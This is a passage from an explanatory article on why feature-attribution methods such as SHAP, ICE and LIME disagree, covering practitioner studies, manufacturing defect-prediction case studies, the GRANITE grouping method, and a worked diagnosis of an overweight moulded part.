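When explanations conflict, data scientists often choose between them by habit. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. 22 of them almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees considered two methods to disagree if they had different top inputs, ordered them differently or gave them opposite signs. All but one said that the raw scores of different methods aren't comparable.

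A separate online study shows how people choose. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for a neural network that predicted whether a defendant was at high risk of reoffending. When participants saw a disagreement, they could pick one explanation or answer "it depends". They picked KernelSHAP 67% of the time and one of the slope-based methods only 7% of the time. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published. Another third said that one explanation matched their intuition better, and 23% said that SHAP and LIME suit tables of data. (LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it.)

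Fourteen of the participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measures such as how faithfully an explanation reflects the model.

Both samples were small and neither study included ICE, but people have continued to use several methods. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 8 of 15 language-processing experts had used SHAP and 7 had used LIME, and some added other methods to compare the results. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that displays two versions of SHAP, LIME and the model's own decision rules side by side. Three specialists found it useful for avoiding too much trust in predictions, though the one without a background in explanation methods had trouble relating the rules to the scores.

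Intuition is a poor way to choose between SHAP and ICE. An engineer who already suspected packing time would have found support in the ICE spread of every part in the moulding study. Sarpong and Commey argue that it is usually a mistake to ask which of two explanations is correct, because each follows from its own assumptions. But SHAP and ICE are easier to compare than most pairs of methods, because both can give an effect in grams, measured from the same reference.

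### Factory studies that combine the two

Some manufacturing studies avoid the conflict by using each method for a different step. *Enhancing the Product Quality of the Injection Process Using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* used SHAP to choose which inputs to control and ICE to set the range for each. The data covered 7,990 car windshield mouldings. Experts at LG Electronics chose 16 controllable inputs, and the researchers trained two boosted-tree models, XGBoost and LightGBM, to predict which parts were defective. The researchers kept the six or seven inputs with the highest average SHAP values. For each one, they allowed only values at which the average of the ICE curves was close to its best, using three tolerances.

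To test the ranges, they counted the defects among recorded test parts that happened to fall inside them.

| Parts counted | Number of parts | Defective | Defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All test parts** | 3,995 | 40 | 1.00% |
| **XGBoost, narrowest ranges** | 971 | 2 | 0.21% |
| **XGBoost, two wider versions** | 2,304 | 20 | 0.87% |
| **LightGBM, widest ranges** | 2,317 | 3 | 0.13% |
| **LightGBM, two narrower versions** | 0 | – | – |

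The drop to 0.13% is too large to put down to chance, since about 23 of those 2,317 parts would have been defective at the original rate. But nobody set the machine to these ranges and made new parts. The parts inside the ranges may have come from a better batch of plastic or a better week, in which case changing the settings would not help. Another problem is that the researchers chose each range separately, and no part in the test data satisfied all of them at once, which is why one row is empty.

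The models were also weak at recognising defects. Each detected 15 of the 40 defects and wrongly flagged 14 good parts. Their accuracy was 99.02%, only slightly above the 99.00% that a model would score by labelling every part good.

Two other studies demonstrate SHAP and ICE together but don't test the combination in production. Mehdiyev and Fettke (2020), in *Local Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Process Monitoring in Manufacturing*, used Shapley values and ICE plots to explain whether parts from a tool and fixture maker would pass inspection. They had too little real production data, so they generated most of their data artificially with help from the company's experts. Marín Díaz (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Explainable AI Methods for Manufacturing Defect Prediction*, applied SHAP, ICE and three other methods to a benchmark of 3,240 production records, but left a formal evaluation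 of the explanations to future work. None of the three studies checked a diagnosis against a known cause.

### Explaining groups of similar products

Regional explanations can reduce the conflict. If packing time has one effect in a hot melt and another in a normal melt, an engineer can group the parts by melt temperature and explain each group separately. Within each group the interaction is gone, so SHAP and ICE agree.

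GRANITE, by Herbinger and colleagues, searches for such groups automatically. It defines the disagreement between two explanations in a group $\Omega$ as

$$R(\Omega) = E_{x \in \Omega}\left[\sum_j \ell\left(\phi_j^{(1)}(x) - \phi_j^{(2)}(x)\right)\right]$$

where $\phi_j^{(1)}$ and $\phi_j^{(2)}$ are the two effects of input $j$, and $\ell$ is a penalty such as the square. To reduce interactions, GRANITE compares the pure effect (partial dependence) with the full effect (ICE). Weaker interactions also bring SHAP closer to both.

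The search works like growing a decision tree:

1. For every pair of products, replace one input's value in the first product with the value from the second, run the model and store the prediction. Repeat this for each input.
2. Use the stored predictions to calculate the pure and full effects and the disagreement between them.
3. Try dividing the products at about 40 values of each input. Recalculate the effects in both halves, using only the products in that half as background data, and keep the division with the least total disagreement.
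4. Divide each half again in the same way, until the tree reaches a set depth or a group would have fewer than 20 products.
5. Undo any division that reduces the disagreement too little to justify an extra group.

GRANITE can also look for groups in which the inputs are nearly independent. In that case it compares marginal with conditional effects instead.

Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on about 17,000 hourly records of bicycle rentals with ten inputs. The effect of the hour peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so GRANITE split the data by working day and hour. The table gives the gap between ICE and partial dependence that remained on test data after grouping, as a percentage of the gap without groups.

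| Model | Depth 1 (up to 2 groups) | Depth 2 (up to 4 groups) | Depth 3 (up to 8 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random forest** | 30% | 11% | 4% |
| **Boosted trees** | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| **Neural network** | 26% | 10% | 3% |

These percentages probably refer to squared differences, since the method's objectives are based on variance. If so, a remaining gap of 4% means the typical difference between the two effects fell to about a fifth of its original size. The gap between marginal and conditional curves shrank less, to between 11% and 16% at depth 3.

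GRANITE works best when an effect changes abruptly, as it does between working days and weekends. A gradual change may need many groups, which makes the result hard to read. The version that Herbinger and colleagues tested reduces either interactions or correlations, but not both. The stored predictions also need memory that grows with the square of the number of products, so Herbinger and colleagues used samples of 1,000.

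A more serious drawback for root cause analysis is that comparing a part only with similar parts can hide a fault they share. The invented part from the start had a hot melt and long packing. If all four combinations in that table are equally common, SHAP over all the parts gives the hot melt −1.375 and long packing +1.625, while the ICE effects are −1.5 and +1.5. Among hot-melt parts alone, both methods give long packing +1.5 and the hot melt zero. The methods now agree, but only because every part in the comparison has the same melt temperature. An engineer can use this group to learn how packing affects parts made with a hot melt, but not whether the hot melt caused the problem.

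Several earlier methods also form groups. VINE clusters ICE curves by their slopes, and CohEx clusters SHAP values, but clusters often have no simple description. REPID, from 2022, uses a tree, so each group has a clear rule such as "working days", but it handles only one input at a time, and the groups usually differ from one input to the next. GADGET (Herbinger and colleagues) extends the approach to several inputs at once and to SHAP dependence plots, and adds a permutation test for detecting which inputs interact.

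### Showing the interactions or training them away

An engineer can also report the interactions separately, as Hiabu and colleagues recommend, and this works well with splitting the data into a few groups. When Herbinger and colleagues set GRANITE to ignore interactions between two inputs and remove only those among three or more, it split the bicycle data only into working days and other days. A separate plot for each kind of day then showed how hour and temperature interact.

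Another idea is to train the model so that its explanations agree. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, added a penalty for disagreement to the usual training objective:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The first term measures prediction errors, the second measures how poorly two explanations correlate, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. They trained neural networks on three datasets with a penalty based on two slope-based methods. On housing data, the share of input pairs that these two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose between methods not used in the penalty, such as LIME and another slope-based method, which went from 56% to 79%. On electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

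Schwarzschild and colleagues added random inputs to the data to check that the explanations had not become meaningless. On the electricity data, LIME ranked at least one of these random inputs among its top five for 11.8% of predictions after normal training and 9.1% after the new training. But they had no correct explanations to compare with and didn't test whether people made better decisions. They acknowledge that agreement alone does not make a model more interpretable.

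SHAP and ICE can also agree and still be wrong, because both can reflect a false link that the model has learned. Training a model so that its SHAP and ICE effects agree would penalise interactions, since only interactions make the two differ when they share a reference. If the real machine has interactions, this would make the model describe it less accurately.

A simpler check is to fit an additive model to the same data. If it predicts almost as well as the black-box model, as ridge regression did in the moulding study, an engineer can use it instead, which removes the conflict between SHAP and ICE.

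### One diagnosis from start to finish

In a final invented example, a part is 0.105 g too heavy. The model predicts an excess of 0.10 g. It is off by 0.005 g, which is its typical error, so the prediction is close enough to be worth explaining. From here on, weights are in hundredths of a gram. The packing pressure was too high, the packing time was too long and the melt was too cold, but the mould temperature was on target.

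The engineer wants to know which settings to return to target so that the next parts are within 3 of the right weight, so the reference is a part made with every setting on target, which the machine has produced many times. The engineer uses this part as the only background product for SHAP and reads each ICE curve at two points, the actual setting and the target.

Before trusting either method, the engineer checks which settings tend to change together. Operators on this line usually pack longer when the melt is cold, to prevent dents in the surface. The records therefore contain very few parts made with a cold melt and a normal packing time, so the model may predict such parts poorly.

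Repeating the SHAP calculation on a second type of model is also worthwhile. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines models that make the same predictions but get different SHAP values. If the engineer's two models have conflicting SHAP values, choosing between SHAP and ICE won't resolve the conflict.

| | Packing pressure | Packing time | Melt temperature | Mould temperature | Sum |
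|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SHAP value** | +5 | +4 | +1 | 0 | +10 |
| **ICE effect** | +5 | +6 | +3 | 0 | +14 |
| **Gap** | 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 | +4 |

SHAP ranks packing pressure first, while ICE ranks packing time first. Both give mould temperature a score of zero. The gaps between the SHAP and ICE scores for packing time and melt temperature suggest that these two settings interact. The size of the interaction should be 4, twice the gap for either setting.

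The engineer checks this by varying these two settings together in the model, keeping the pressure as high as it was in the faulty part. They then run a trial on the machine, making several parts at each combination of settings, much as Hitachi ABB tested its suspect machines on a single batch of wafers.

| Packing time | Melt temperature | Similar parts on record | Predicted excess | Average excess in the trial |
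|---|---|---|---|---|
| On target | On target | 140 | +5 | +5 |
| Too long | On target | 35 | +7 | +7 |
| On target | Too cold | 2 | +4 | +6 |
| Too long | Too cold | 60 | +10 | +10 |

The model's prediction was wrong for the one combination that was rare in its training data. The predictions give an interaction of 10 − 7 − 4 + 5 = 4, but the measured weights give 10 − 7 − 6 + 5 = 2. With the measured weights, the ICE effect of packing time falls from 6 to 4. Parts in the trial with only the pressure reset are 5 too heavy, as predicted, so the ICE effect of packing pressure stays at 5 and is now the largest, as it is under SHAP. If the same correction applies at normal pressure, the SHAP values become 5 for pressure, 3 for packing time and 2 for melt temperature.

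No single change brings the excess within tolerance. Resetting the pressure leaves an excess of 5, resetting the packing time leaves 6, and resetting the melt leaves 7. Resetting both pressure and packing time should leave about 1, which is within tolerance, though the engineer should make a few more parts to confirm it.

The engineer still has to find out why the settings changed. Here, the operator packed longer because the melt was cold. If the melt had been at the right temperature, the packing time would have been right too, and the excess weight would have been 5 instead of 10. The cold melt therefore led to half of the excess, although both SHAP and ICE ranked it last of the three faults.
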